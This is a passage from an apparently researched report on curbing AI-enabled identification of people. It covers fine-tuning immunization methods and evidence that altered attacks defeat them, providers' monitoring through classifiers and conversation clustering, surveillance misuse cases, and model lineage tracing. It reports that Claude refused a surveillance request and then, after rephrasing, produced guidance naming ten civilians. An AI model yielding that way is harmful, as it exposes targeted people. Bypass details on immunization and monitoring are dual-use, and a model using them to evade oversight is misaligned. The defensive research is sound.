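The matrix $K$ describes how the task's data vary, and $\theta$ is the matrix that turns inputs into features. $H$ describes how the probe's error curves as its weights change, and $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are its curvature in the steepest and flattest directions. If $w_t$ is the probe's weights after $t$ steps and $w^*$ is the best possible weights, then with a suitable fixed step size

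$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t} \|w_0 - w^*\|^2$$

The probe finishes after one step when $\kappa$ is 1, but when $\kappa$ is large, the bracket is close to 1 and the guarantee shrinks slowly. The developer therefore wants a $\theta$ that makes $\kappa$ large for the forbidden task and small for the permitted one.

An invented example with two measurements per input shows how one $\theta$ can do both. In the forbidden task's data, the two measurements vary equally. In the permitted task's data, the second has 100 times the variance of the first. The developer multiplies the second measurement by 0.1:

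$$\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$\theta^{\top}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta^{\top}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 100 \end{pmatrix}\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The forbidden task's condition number rises from 1 to 100, and the permitted task's falls from 100 to 1. A probe for the forbidden task used to need one step. Its first weight still reaches the correct value in one step, but its second weight now covers 1% of the remaining distance at each step, so it needs about 230 steps to cover 90% of the initial distance.

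The features have lost no information, so a probe that trains for long enough will be as accurate as before. Also, if the data for both tasks vary most in the same directions and in the same order, no $\theta$ can slow one task and speed up the other.

Zheng and colleagues turned this into extra terms in the training objective and applied them to two image networks already trained on ImageNet. The forbidden tasks were recognising car models and identifying which country a photograph comes from, using the Country211 test. The table shows how much each forbidden task's condition number grew and what happened to ordinary object recognition.

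| Network | Forbidden task | Condition number | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Car models | × 2.4 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
| ResNet18 | Country | × 3.3 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
| ViT | Car models | × 7.9 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| ViT | Country | × 20.9 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

For the older ResNet18, the developer loses several points of accuracy on the intended task, and an attacker needs perhaps two or three times as many steps, according to the formula. That is a small obstacle, because a probe takes about as little compute to train as any model. The larger factors for ViT, a newer type of network, came with no loss of accuracy. The theory covers only linear features, so the formula is a rough guide for both networks.

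### Locked encoders

A company that sells embeddings through a programming interface faces the same attack, because customers can train any head on the embeddings they receive. *Probe-Me-Not* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to protect the encoder, the part of the model that produces the embeddings. The method finds weights that matter for the forbidden data but not for the permitted data and changes only those, which were fewer than one in a thousand in tests on digits. It then trains new heads to get around the protection and adjusts the weights again, much like Henderson and colleagues' two loops.

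There are three versions, for developers with labelled examples of the forbidden task, with unlabelled examples, or with only a description. In the third version, a language model turns the description into prompts for an image generator, which supplies stand-in pictures. The researchers tested all three by trying to stop a small image network from telling types of military vehicle apart:

| Version | Military vehicles | Permitted objects |
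|---|---|---|
| No lock | 60.6% | 96.6% |
| Labelled examples | 11.5% | 94.2% |
| Unlabelled examples | 18.3% | 93.4% |
| Description only | 23.7% | 92.9% |

The description-only result depended on repeatedly refining the prompts. With a single set of prompts, the probe still reached about 40%.

The lock also impaired tasks that were not forbidden. Recognition of ordinary vehicles and animals got slightly worse, and recognition of weapons declined more, apparently because the network no longer used features such as gun barrels. When the forbidden and permitted data were very similar, the lock could fail almost completely. In one test with unlabelled examples, the lock was meant to stop a network that read house numbers from being used on another set of coloured digits, but accuracy on those digits fell only from 97.0% to 94.0%.

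Ding and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change the encoder itself. This assumption is reasonable for a hosted service but not for an open-weight model, whose users can fine-tune every layer.

### Resisting all unauthorised fine-tuning

*SOPHON* (2024) introduced the term *non-fine-tunable learning* for training that preserves a model's original performance but limits what fine-tuning can achieve in restricted areas. Like the methods above, it requires the developer to know what to restrict. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues tried to remove that requirement by making a language model resist fine-tuning for any purpose.

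Private-mask pre-training has to start at the beginning of a model's training. After a short warm-up, the developer selects the 70% of the weights that respond most strongly to the training data. The list of these weights is the *mask*. The rest of pre-training changes only the selected weights and leaves the others at their starting values, although the model uses all its weights to produce answers. The developer then publishes the weights and keeps the mask secret. Someone who fine-tunes the model without the mask also changes the untrained 30%, which tends to disrupt what the model learned in pre-training.

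The team trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model in this way and an ordinary one for comparison, then fully fine-tuned both on a standard set of language tasks. Across the nine reported scores, fine-tuning raised the ordinary model's average from 38.4% to 68.6%, a gain of 30 points, and the masked model's from 42.2% to 59.6%, a gain of 17 points. The masked model was harder to fine-tune but still improved, so "non-fine-tunable" overstates the result.

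Both models were also trained on only about 160 million tokens (words or parts of words), very little for models of this size. Pre-training on far more text could make the protection stronger or weaker. The researchers argue that an attacker couldn't work out the mask from the published weights, but they considered only an attacker who knows little about how the method works.

The drawbacks fall mostly on legitimate users. Fine-tuning the masked model gives 76.0% accuracy instead of 83.1% at judging whether a film review is positive, and 63.8% instead of 79.4% at judging whether a passage answers a question. The developer can give trusted users the mask, but this recovers only part of the lost accuracy. Users also have to ask for permission, which removes much of the reason for publishing weights, and a small company or an independent safety researcher may not get it. A single trusted user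 could also make the mask available to everyone by leaking it.

The method also doesn't restrict anything that the model can do without further training, such as naming a writer when asked.

### Changing what the attacker does

A developer who immunizes a model has to guess how attackers will train it. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that guess is wrong. They tested four published immunization methods, changing the attack's training data, training settings or starting weights one at a time. To change the starting weights, they rewrote the published weights in a form that gives exactly the same outputs.

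Two of the methods, IMMA and MIMA, train against a simulated attacker, as task blocking does. A third, CLAMP, aims to keep even long fine-tuning runs from making progress. The fourth is Zheng and colleagues' condition-number method. IMMA, MIMA and CLAMP were tested on stopping an image generator from learning to imitate particular artists. The table shows how much immunization lowered the similarity between the generator's pictures and the artist's style, compared with an unprotected generator fine-tuned in the same way. Zero means no protection. The figures are averages over five artists or, for MIMA, over four groups of artists.

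| Method | Expected attack | Changed data | Changed settings | Changed starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA | 20.0% | 6.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| MIMA | 20.8% | 8.2% | −5.3% | – |
| CLAMP | 29.5% | 15.5% | 9.2% | 9.6% |

Every change removed roughly half of the protection or more, and one left the immunized generator slightly easier to misuse than the original. None of the changes is expensive. But the protection did not always disappear. For one artist, CLAMP's protection against changed data fell from 37.2% to 31.9%.

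The condition-number method was weak even against the attack it was designed for, lowering a probe's accuracy at recognising car models from 28.3% to 22.7%, a relative reduction of about 20%. The reduction shrank to about 14.5% with a different standard training algorithm and to about zero with slightly altered training images. On a second set of vehicle photographs, it fell from 35.6% to 10.1% with the different algorithm, but only to 26.6% with the altered images.

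Li and colleagues also tested CLAMP on three small language models that had learned to refuse harmful requests. After the expected fine-tuning, the immunized models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time. After fine-tuning on altered data, they did so 60% to 82% of the time, about as often as unprotected models trained on the same data.

The researchers tested whether preparing for more kinds of attack would help. Immunizing a generator with five captions instead of one left IMMA's average protection against a new caption at 8.8%, compared with 9.1% before. Preparing for the changed training setting did not restore the protection either. These are simple countermeasures, and a developer could try many more variations at once, but the results suggest that the methods train a model to resist particular attacks more than the forbidden task itself.

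### Newer defences

Another paper from November 2026, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues), explains part of the weakness. The formula for the probe gives only an upper limit on the remaining distance, so a large condition number allows slow training but does not guarantee it. In the two-measurement example, the first weight was correct after one step. If the forbidden task depends mostly on the first measurement, the probe is nearly trained by then, even with a condition number of 100.

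Their method, BECON, is therefore also designed to put the model on a plateau, where small changes to the weights barely reduce the error on the harmful task. The team tested it on Llama-2-7B, an older open-weight language model, by fine-tuning the protected model only on harmful examples. The table shows how often the model then gave harmful answers, with results for two earlier defences. One epoch is one pass through the training data.

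| Epochs | BECON | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 13.0% | 42.6% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 16.3% | 50.6% |
| 20 | 27.5% | 15.7% | 54.5% |
| 50 | 50.2% | 43.4% | 55.1% |
| 100 | 52.5% | 55.8% | 54.9% |

BECON resisted a short attack very well but barely resisted a long one. Its developers say it slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. It also lowered the model's score on a test of school science questions from 76.3% to 71.7%, though it raised some other scores.

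Nguyen and colleagues got better results for a hosted fine-tuning service, where the provider chooses the training settings. When a fifth of a customer's examples were harmful, an ordinary model gave harmful answers 23.9% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 3.7% for the BECON model. Immunization therefore seems most useful to providers that keep control of the weights, although open-weight developers need it more.

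The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared defences that act before, during or after fine-tuning. Defences that acted at only one stage rarely stopped attacks from another, and the survey lists protection that works across different training settings as an open problem.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

Henderson and colleagues expected attackers to find ways around any particular technique, but they argued that each imperfect safeguard still makes misuse harder. A person who follows an online tutorial with its default settings may give up when fine-tuning fails, and an attacker with little computing power may not be able to run 100 epochs.

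The argument is weaker when an attacker needs only a few more attempts. Henderson and colleagues' own measure assumes an attacker who searches for the best settings, and by that standard the methods in the November tests often failed. One skilled person can also publish the finished model so that nobody else has to repeat the work. For open weights, immunization is perhaps best seen as a way to stop careless or poorly equipped users. A developer shouldn't rely on it when deciding whether a model is safe to publish. The worst-case fine-tuning that OpenAI used on gpt-oss would be a good way to test how much protection it adds.

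### Faces, voices and writing

None of these experiments tried to stop a model from identifying faces or voices. The closest ones tried to stop models from recognising a person's gender from a biography or the country shown in a photograph.

Faces seem like a hard case because the developer would have to immunize the model with photographs of some people, while an attacker would train it on others. Li and colleagues tested a similar mismatch by applying the condition-number method with computer-generated pictures of the forbidden objects instead of real ones. Its protection fell from 21.0% to 6.7% on car models and from 35.6% to 6.5% on the second set of vehicles.

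The forbidden and permitted tasks may also rely on the same features, in which case a method that slows one will probably slow the other. Recognising objects and recognising people seemed to share features in one of the models that Metz and colleagues fine-tuned.

Identification by voice may be easier to block in a model that only transcribes speech, since the transcript mostly doesn't depend on who is speaking. It would be much harder to block in an assistant that has to follow a conversation between several people, because the assistant needs to tell their voices apart.

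Immunization also targets later training, but many kinds of identification don't need any. Someone can compare two CLIP embeddings directly or ask a language model who wrote a text. To prevent this, the developer would first have to remove the ability and then stop others from restoring it.

Nguyen and colleagues tried this combination on dangerous biological knowledge. After a standard method removed the knowledge, the model answered 26% of multiple-choice questions correctly. Three epochs of retraining raised its score to 51%, but with BECON the score stayed at 26%. When the attacker had 60 examples to retrain on, the scores were 63% without BECON and 36% with it. A similar approach might make it harder to restore a model's memory of who writes in what style. But that memory probably comes from a great many ordinary documents, so removing it without damaging the model's general knowledge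 of people and their work could be much more difficult.

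## What providers of hosted models can see

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor how people use it and block their access, but it sees only the work they do on that model. For example, an operation that OpenAI exposed in February 2025 did part of its work on ChatGPT and apparently did the rest elsewhere.

### The "Peer Review" accounts

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a group of banned ChatGPT accounts whose users were developing and promoting a tool for monitoring social media. OpenAI called the operation "Peer Review" and did not publish the number of accounts.

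The users asked for help researching American think tanks and politicians in several countries. They uploaded screenshots of English documents for translation and analysis, including announcements of protests for Uyghur rights in Western cities. They also generated comments about Chinese dissident groups, edited sales material for the tool and debugged its code.

According to the sales material, the tool collected posts from platforms such as X, Facebook, Telegram and Reddit. It looked for discussions of Chinese politics, especially calls to join demonstrations, and sent the results to Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. These descriptions don't show that the tool could identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts,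 though collecting their posts would be a first step.

OpenAI could see everything the users typed or uploaded, including an end-of-year performance review one of them was writing. It could also see that they wrote in Chinese during mainland Chinese business hours, at a pace that suggested people rather than a program were typing. It concluded that the accounts probably came from China.

The tool itself did not appear to run on OpenAI's models. Its code referred most often to Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta that is small enough to run on a good home computer, and to Ollama, a program for running such models locally. OpenAI could not tell whether or where anyone had used the code. It also could not verify the claims about embassies and agents, which might have been exaggerated to impress buyers.

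OpenAI therefore saw people building and promoting the tool but did not see anyone using it. The bans ended those people's access to its models for programming and editing, but could not affect a copy of Llama on someone else's computer. OpenAI acknowledged that assessing the operation's impact would require information from others, including anyone running the open models.

### Rules on identifying people

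Monitoring starts with rules about what users may do. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban face recognition databases built without people's consent. They also ban real-time remote identification in public spaces using biometric data, such as measurements of a face or voice, and collecting or profiling private information without authorisation. No rule specifically mentions naming an anonymous author or finding where a photograph was taken, but the rule on private information probably covers many harmful cases of both.

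Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific. It bans tracking people without their consent through their location, biometrics or online activity, whether live or in stored data, and gives face recognition as an example. It also bans improving surveillance tools, which would cover the kind of coding help the Peer Review users wanted. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies. In separate guidance on agents, Anthropic forbids using them with face recognition software or websites, which also prohibits connecting Claude to a face search engine.

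Anthropic also forbids using people's pseudonymous activity to identify or locate them, but only when the aim is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. This allows for legitimate research, but enforcing the rule requires judging the user's intentions, which may not be clear from the request.

OpenAI relied more on checking applications before launch until November 2022, when it stopped requiring developers to register them and switched to automated and manual monitoring. Unlike registration, monitoring can show what customers actually do and not just what they plan to do, though sometimes too late. OpenAI's 2026 rules require advance approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and for businesses that resell direct access to its models. Without such checks, a reseller could hide thousands of users behind a single account.

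### From a flagged request to a ban

Providers usually check first with automated *classifiers*, which are models that score a request or an answer for signs of a forbidden use. A high score can block the answer or flag it for later review. Anthropic warns that a blocked answer doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule.

A single flag is weak evidence that a request belongs to a surveillance project. Suppose 10 of every million requests belong to such projects, and a classifier flags half of those and 0.5% of all other requests. It would flag about 5,000 requests per million, and only five of them would belong to surveillance projects.

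Counting flags for each account works much better. An ordinary user who sends 200 requests will get one false flag on average, and the chance of getting ten or more is about one in ten million. A user whose 200 requests include 40 about a surveillance project will get about 20 flags. This calculation assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent, but in practice they aren't. A journalist who writes about surveillance every day might get as many flags as someone building a surveillance tool.

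OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or editing code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. OpenAI therefore looks at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated requests. This matters for identification because individually harmless requests can combine into a search for someone's name.

Classifiers find only the kinds of misuse they were built to detect. Clio, a system Anthropic introduced in 2024, can reveal unexpected patterns without anyone reading each conversation. A language model summarises the conversations, leaving out private details, and software groups similar summaries using their embeddings. A model then names and describes each group for analysts, and Clio drops groups that are too small. In one case, Clio revealed a network of accounts generating spam for search engines,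 although no single conversation had broken the rules.

A similar system might detect hundreds of accounts asking where strangers' photographs were taken. It would be less likely to detect a lone stalker, whose requests might not form a large enough group. To act on a suspicious group, the provider has to trace it to particular accounts, which removes some of the privacy that grouping offered.

Human investigators then read the relevant conversations and look for evidence elsewhere. Anthropic's leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. OpenAI's investigators compare text generated on ChatGPT with social media posts, and have found some scam accounts after a tip from Meta.

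The provider can warn users, limit their access or close their accounts. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). This total covers every kind of violation, so it is a poor measure of how often people use Claude for identification. Banned users can return with a new account. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China, but users there have reached them through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

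### Checks on hosted fine-tuning

When a customer fine-tunes a model on the provider's servers, the provider can check the training data, the finished model and later requests to it. Checking the data can catch obvious problems before training starts, such as thousands of portraits labelled with names, or examples that teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

Such checks are much weaker when each example looks harmless, as with voice recordings that could be used either to build a transcription product or to track callers. The labels don't need to include anyone's name, because the customer can keep the list of names elsewhere. Training on harmless-looking examples can also weaken a model's refusals, even if the customer didn't intend it.

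Testing the finished model can reveal changes that were not obvious from the data. The provider could measure how well the model compares the voices of strangers before and after training. A jump as large as the one Ren and colleagues produced in Kimi-Audio would be easy to detect, but the provider would still have to find out why the customer wanted the ability.

These tests detect only the abilities the provider thinks to measure. Questions about weapons and hacking would not reveal that a model had become good at comparing voices. A model can also behave normally on a standard test and differently on other inputs, as password-locked models do. The provider therefore has to keep monitoring the model after approving it, which it can do as long as the finished model stays on its servers.

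### Later surveillance cases

Several later users also asked for help designing surveillance tools that they apparently planned to run elsewhere. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes one who asked for project plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan six social media platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. Another asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of trips by people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used either system.

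OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a similar request for a system that would collect posts by "key persons", download their videos and send risk warnings. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but did not suggest how to collect it.

In the October report, one user asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not answer either question. This is limited reassurance, because the agents Lermen and colleagues tested also used public information and often found the right person.

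OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a case in which a refusal apparently didn't stop the operation. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found one of the campaign's hashtags on several platforms, so the progress report was probably not entirely invented.

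The same user's reports described a much larger effort to silence critics, with 300 operators in one province. According to the reports, teams there had experimented with two open-weight language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which detects objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this, and it learned about the work only because the user wanted help with the paperwork.

Anthropic found cases in which Claude played a more direct part. Its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents, among other misuse. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) mentions users linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran. A single consultant working for Mali's security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects mobile phone data.

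*Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) summarises more of Anthropic's findings, including that state-linked organisations, contractors and spyware vendors used Claude both to build surveillance systems and to run them. One system automatically reviewed 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day. When a hosted model helps run such a system, its provider can see much more of the operation than if the model had only helped build it, and a ban can interrupt the operation until the operators switch to another model.

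Anthropic's safeguards did not always work. In one case, Claude refused to write a surveillance report, but after the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named 10 civilians. In another, the surveillance system ran entirely on a local model, so Anthropic could ban the account but, as with Peer Review, could not disable the system.

Identifying people is also useful to criminals. Anthropic (2025) lists a case in which someone analysed logs from data-stealing malware to build profiles of the victims.

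Three researchers at Citizen Lab, which studies digital surveillance, responded to Anthropic's September report with suggestions for better detection. They recommend looking for combinations of activities, such as monitoring social media, finding people's locations and inferring their political views, instead of relying on keywords about repression. They also want companies to warn communities targeted by surveillance. Google and Apple already warn their own users about state-backed attacks, but a person whom a government uses Claude to investigate may never have used Claude themselves.

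### Objections to monitoring

Monitoring is itself a form of surveillance. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and jobs, and a provider looking for the few who misuse its model has to process everyone's conversations. Grouping conversations reduces how much staff read, but software still analyses the text.

Enforcing rules against the misuse of face data may also require a company to collect more personal data, including face data. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, a policy effective from July 2026 lets Anthropic require some users to submit government identification and a selfie. This verification happens with the user's knowledge, which makes it very different from searching for strangers.

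Monitoring is easiest to justify when a hosted model can do something harmful that free software can't. This seems to be true of identifying anonymous writers but not of comparing faces, so watching for attempts to identify writers could prevent more harm than watching for face comparisons.

Another objection is that journalists and researchers make many of the same requests as abusers. The journalists who tested Muse asked it to find Iranian dissidents, and a government agent might have used the same words. Anthropic's rules allow journalism unless it serves a prohibited purpose, and OpenAI lets users appeal and grants exceptions to specific partners. Even so, a ban could disrupt an investigation, and an appeal may require a journalist to reveal confidential work to the provider.

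Anthropic lets some cybersecurity and life science users apply for adjusted safeguards. A similar programme for investigators might reduce mistaken bans, but it would favour established organisations over freelancers. Anthropic may also change its restrictions in contracts with some government customers, and OpenAI can approve police and intelligence uses, although it prohibits using its tools for mass domestic surveillance. Whether an activity is a violation may therefore depend on the customer.

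The threat reports are also a poor guide to how common misuse is, because they describe only what the companies caught and chose to publish. OpenAI reported over 40 abusive networks of all kinds between February 2024 and October 2025, and it called its evidence on Chinese government-linked users a "limited snapshot". Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel rather than typical misuse. The reports probably underrepresent careful users who spread their work across several providers, and approved government use would not appear as misuse.

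A rise in published cases could mean more abuse, better detection or just more reporting. Providers could better estimate what they miss by hiring testers to run realistic surveillance projects with fictional targets, without telling the monitoring team. If the team caught 12 of 40 such projects, the provider would know that it was missing most projects of that kind. The result would cover only the tactics the testers tried and the work they did on the provider's own model.

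## Tracing what becomes of downloaded models

When people run a model on their own computers, its developer cannot monitor how they use it or cut off their access. But some people publish the versions they have altered, called *derivative models*, which leaves a public record. Much of it is on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share and download models.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can add a tag naming the model it came from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the tags and descriptions of 1.86 million models and linked each derivative to its declared parent. The family trees cover fine-tuned models, adapters such as LoRA matrices, merged models, and copies with compressed weights. One of IBM's Granite language models had 146 known descendants over five generations, and 13 of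 its 18 direct children were compressed copies. Some other families reached nearly 40 generations.

The researchers then compared derivatives with their parent models. The task differed in 23% of the pairs with a recorded task, and the licence differed in 15% of pairs. Derivatives also tended to list fewer languages, usually keeping English, and their descriptions were about half as long as their parents'. About 30% of derivatives had descriptions that included a note about being automatically generated.

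A new task label is a visible sign that a model has been repurposed, but the labels are very broad. Someone could turn an object classifier into a tool that identifies people and still truthfully label it "image classification". The shorter descriptions make such a change even harder to notice.

Licences tended to become more permissive. Google's Gemma licence restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the licence. When a derivative of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts how the model is used. Relabelling a model may breach the original licence, but the next person to download it may never learn of the restrictions.

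Laufer and colleagues also compared the text of models' tags and descriptions. They found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, and they conclude that models change quickly and in similar directions. However, they did not compare the models' weights or abilities, and some of the resemblance may come from fine-tuning software that fills in the same text for everyone.

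The trees include only declared links. An uploader can omit the parent or name the wrong one, and a derivative that nobody uploads doesn't appear. This gap matters for identification because a company that builds a face search tool from an open model has little reason to publish the result.

Download counts are also a poor measure of how much a model is used. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found that automated software kept downloading some old models that hardly anyone used. To reduce this distortion, the study counted at most one download per user per day. Counts can also understate use, because a single download can serve a whole company, or someone can copy the file and pass it on.

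Many people get a model from someone other than its original developer. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. A developer that counts only downloads from its own page therefore misses many users.

### Counting deepfake models

Public listings can still reveal a lot about a harmful use that people advertise. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 listed models made to generate pictures of particular real people. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators and their derivatives. Together, the models had been downloaded just under 15 million times since November 2022.

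The study examined over 2,000 derivatives of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Flux in more detail, and 96% of them targeted women. The people depicted ranged from celebrities to Instagram users without large followings. The listings' metadata suggested that many of the models were meant to produce sexual images, although the hosting sites' terms ostensibly prohibited such material.

These figures measure supply and demand better than harm. Models were downloaded about 430 times each on average, but someone who downloads a model may create thousands of images or none. The study describes its results as probably "a fraction of the full story", since it could not count models that people kept private or shared elsewhere.

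The same method would probably find far fewer models that identify faces. A person who shares a deepfake model has to indicate whom it depicts so that others looking for that person can find it, but someone who trains a model to recognise 200 protesters can use it without sharing it.

### Establishing descent without a declaration

When a derivative's listing doesn't name its parent, investigators can look for signs of descent in the model itself. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure an owner could follow. The owner first compares the suspect model's behaviour with the original's, without access to the suspect's weights, and requests those weights through legal channels if the similarities are strong enough. The same kind of check can expose people who falsely claim that a successful model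 descends from theirs.

The first comparison can work well for language models. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran an existing test that compares models' outputs. It detected 146 of 160 true parent-child pairs and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. At that rate, searching a site with a million unrelated models would produce about 400 false alarms, though the rate is uncertain because it rests on a single error.

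Similarity alone doesn't show which model came first. Li and colleagues' own method finds the direction by comparing the weights of the two models with those of a third from the same family, which they call a witness. If $\theta_A$ is the list of all the weights in model $A$, the method calculates

$$C(A; B, W) = \cos\big(\theta_B - \theta_A,\ \theta_W - \theta_A\big)$$

The method measures how closely the direction from $A$ to $B$ matches the direction from $A$ to the witness $W$. It then repeats the calculation starting from $B$ and picks the model with the lower value as the parent.

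An example with two weights shows why this works. Suppose the parent is at (0, 0) and two people fine-tune it separately, producing children at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Seen from the parent, the two children lie at right angles, so the cosine is 0. Seen from the first child, the parent and the other child are 45 degrees apart, so the cosine is 0.71. In real language models, the average cosine was 0.02 from the parent and 0.55 from the child.

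The method picked the right parent 95.3% of the time in a test on 176 language models from 16 families. Two earlier methods, which use no witness, were right 74% to 77% of the time. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from public declarations, so some apparent errors could be mistakes in those declarations. The method needs all three models' weights and works only within a known family. The researchers did not establish that it would work if someone deliberately disguised a model's ancestry.

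### Inferring a family tree from likelihoods

In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (November 2026), Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues tried to reconstruct the family trees of language models without access to their weights. Their method relies on the fact that fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to the answers it trained on. A child model starts from its parent's weights, so it inherits much of that increase, and its own fine-tuning adds to it.

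The investigator gives every model the same questions and answers from several tasks. For a candidate parent $f$ and child $m$, the change on task $t$ is

$$d_t = \frac{1}{n_t} \sum_{i=1}^{n_t} \big(\ell_m(i) - \ell_f(i)\big)$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of questions for the task, and $\ell_m(i)$ is the average log-probability that model $m$ gives to each token of the $i$-th answer. If $f$ is the true parent and $m$ trained on one new task, only that task should show a large rise. The method therefore scores each possible link by

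$$\text{score} = d_{(1)} - \max\big(d_{(2)},\ |d_{\min}|\big)$$

where $d_{(1)}$ and $d_{(2)}$ are the two largest changes and $d_{\min}$ is the lowest.

Suppose someone fine-tunes an original model on maths and then fine-tunes the result on translation. The table gives invented changes for three possible links.

| Candidate parent → child | Maths | Translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original → translation model | +0.6 | +0.5 | 0.1 |
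| Maths model → translation model | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Translation model → maths model | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The correct link has the highest score. The link to the original scores low because performance improved on two tasks, which suggests a missing generation. The reversed link scores below zero because performance on one task got worse. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

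Ogawa and colleagues tested this on 25 small trees they had built. The next table shows how often each method found a model's true parent, depending on whether the investigator had the actual training examples or only similar ones.

| Method | Training examples | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Assume every model comes directly from the original | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Link models with similar outputs | 62.0% | 50.7% |
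| Likelihood method | 74.0% | 55.8% |

Without the training examples, the likelihood method is only slightly better than comparing outputs. On the trees built from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, its accuracy fell to 23.3%, lower than the accuracy of assuming every model came directly from the original. Comparing weights found every link in all the trees but could not show which model in each pair was the parent.

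The test was also easier than a real investigation because the researchers knew the original model and every fine-tuning task, and no model was missing from the trees. The method might suit a company that supplies its own data to a contractor and wants to check which model the contractor fine-tuned. It is much less useful for tracing an undeclared derivative, because the investigator usually won't know what data the model was trained on.

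### When someone replaces the head

Developers can also prepare a *model fingerprint*, a measurable trait that lets them recognise models derived from their own. For an image classifier, this is often a set of altered pictures that the original model and those derived from it label in an unusual way. The developer keeps the pictures secret and later tests a suspect model on them. If it gives the same labels, it probably derives from the original.

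This test fails if someone replaces the head with one that produces a different kind of answer. An object detector draws boxes around objects, and a segmentation model assigns every pixel to a category, so neither gives a single label to compare. Geng and colleagues designed UniReFP, published in November 2026, for this situation. If the original model is $f(x) = H(G(x))$, with backbone $G$ and head $H$, the repurposed model is

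$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = H_{\text{new}}\big(\Psi(G(x))\big)$$

where $\Psi$ is any added part that adapts the backbone's features for the new head. The person repurposing the model usually fine-tunes the result as well, which changes the backbone slightly. UniReFP assumes that the backbone still responds to certain pictures in a recognisable way, and it looks for that response in which categories the new model reports, whatever form its answers take.

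To create the fingerprints, the owner first needs a *surrogate classifier*, a model that uses the original backbone and lists the categories present in a picture. If the original is already a classifier, it can serve as the surrogate. Otherwise, the owner freezes the backbone and trains a new head.

The owner then takes 100 training pictures, divides them into ten groups of ten, and randomly chooses five categories for each group. An algorithm makes small changes to the pictures to minimise

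$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + L_{\text{features}} - L_{\text{scatter}} + \lambda L_{\text{change}}$$

The first term falls when the surrogate assigns the five chosen categories to every picture in the group, whatever the pictures show. The second falls when the backbone's features for the ten pictures are close together. $L_{\text{scatter}}$ measures how much the outputs of unrelated classifiers vary within the group, and it is subtracted so that more variation lowers the total. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the changes small. On the datasets tested, creating fingerprints for a classifier took no more than about two minutes.

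To test a suspect, the owner shows it the 100 pictures and reduces each answer to a list of categories. A detector that finds three dogs and a bus becomes "dog, bus". UniReFP then calculates a *consistency score*:

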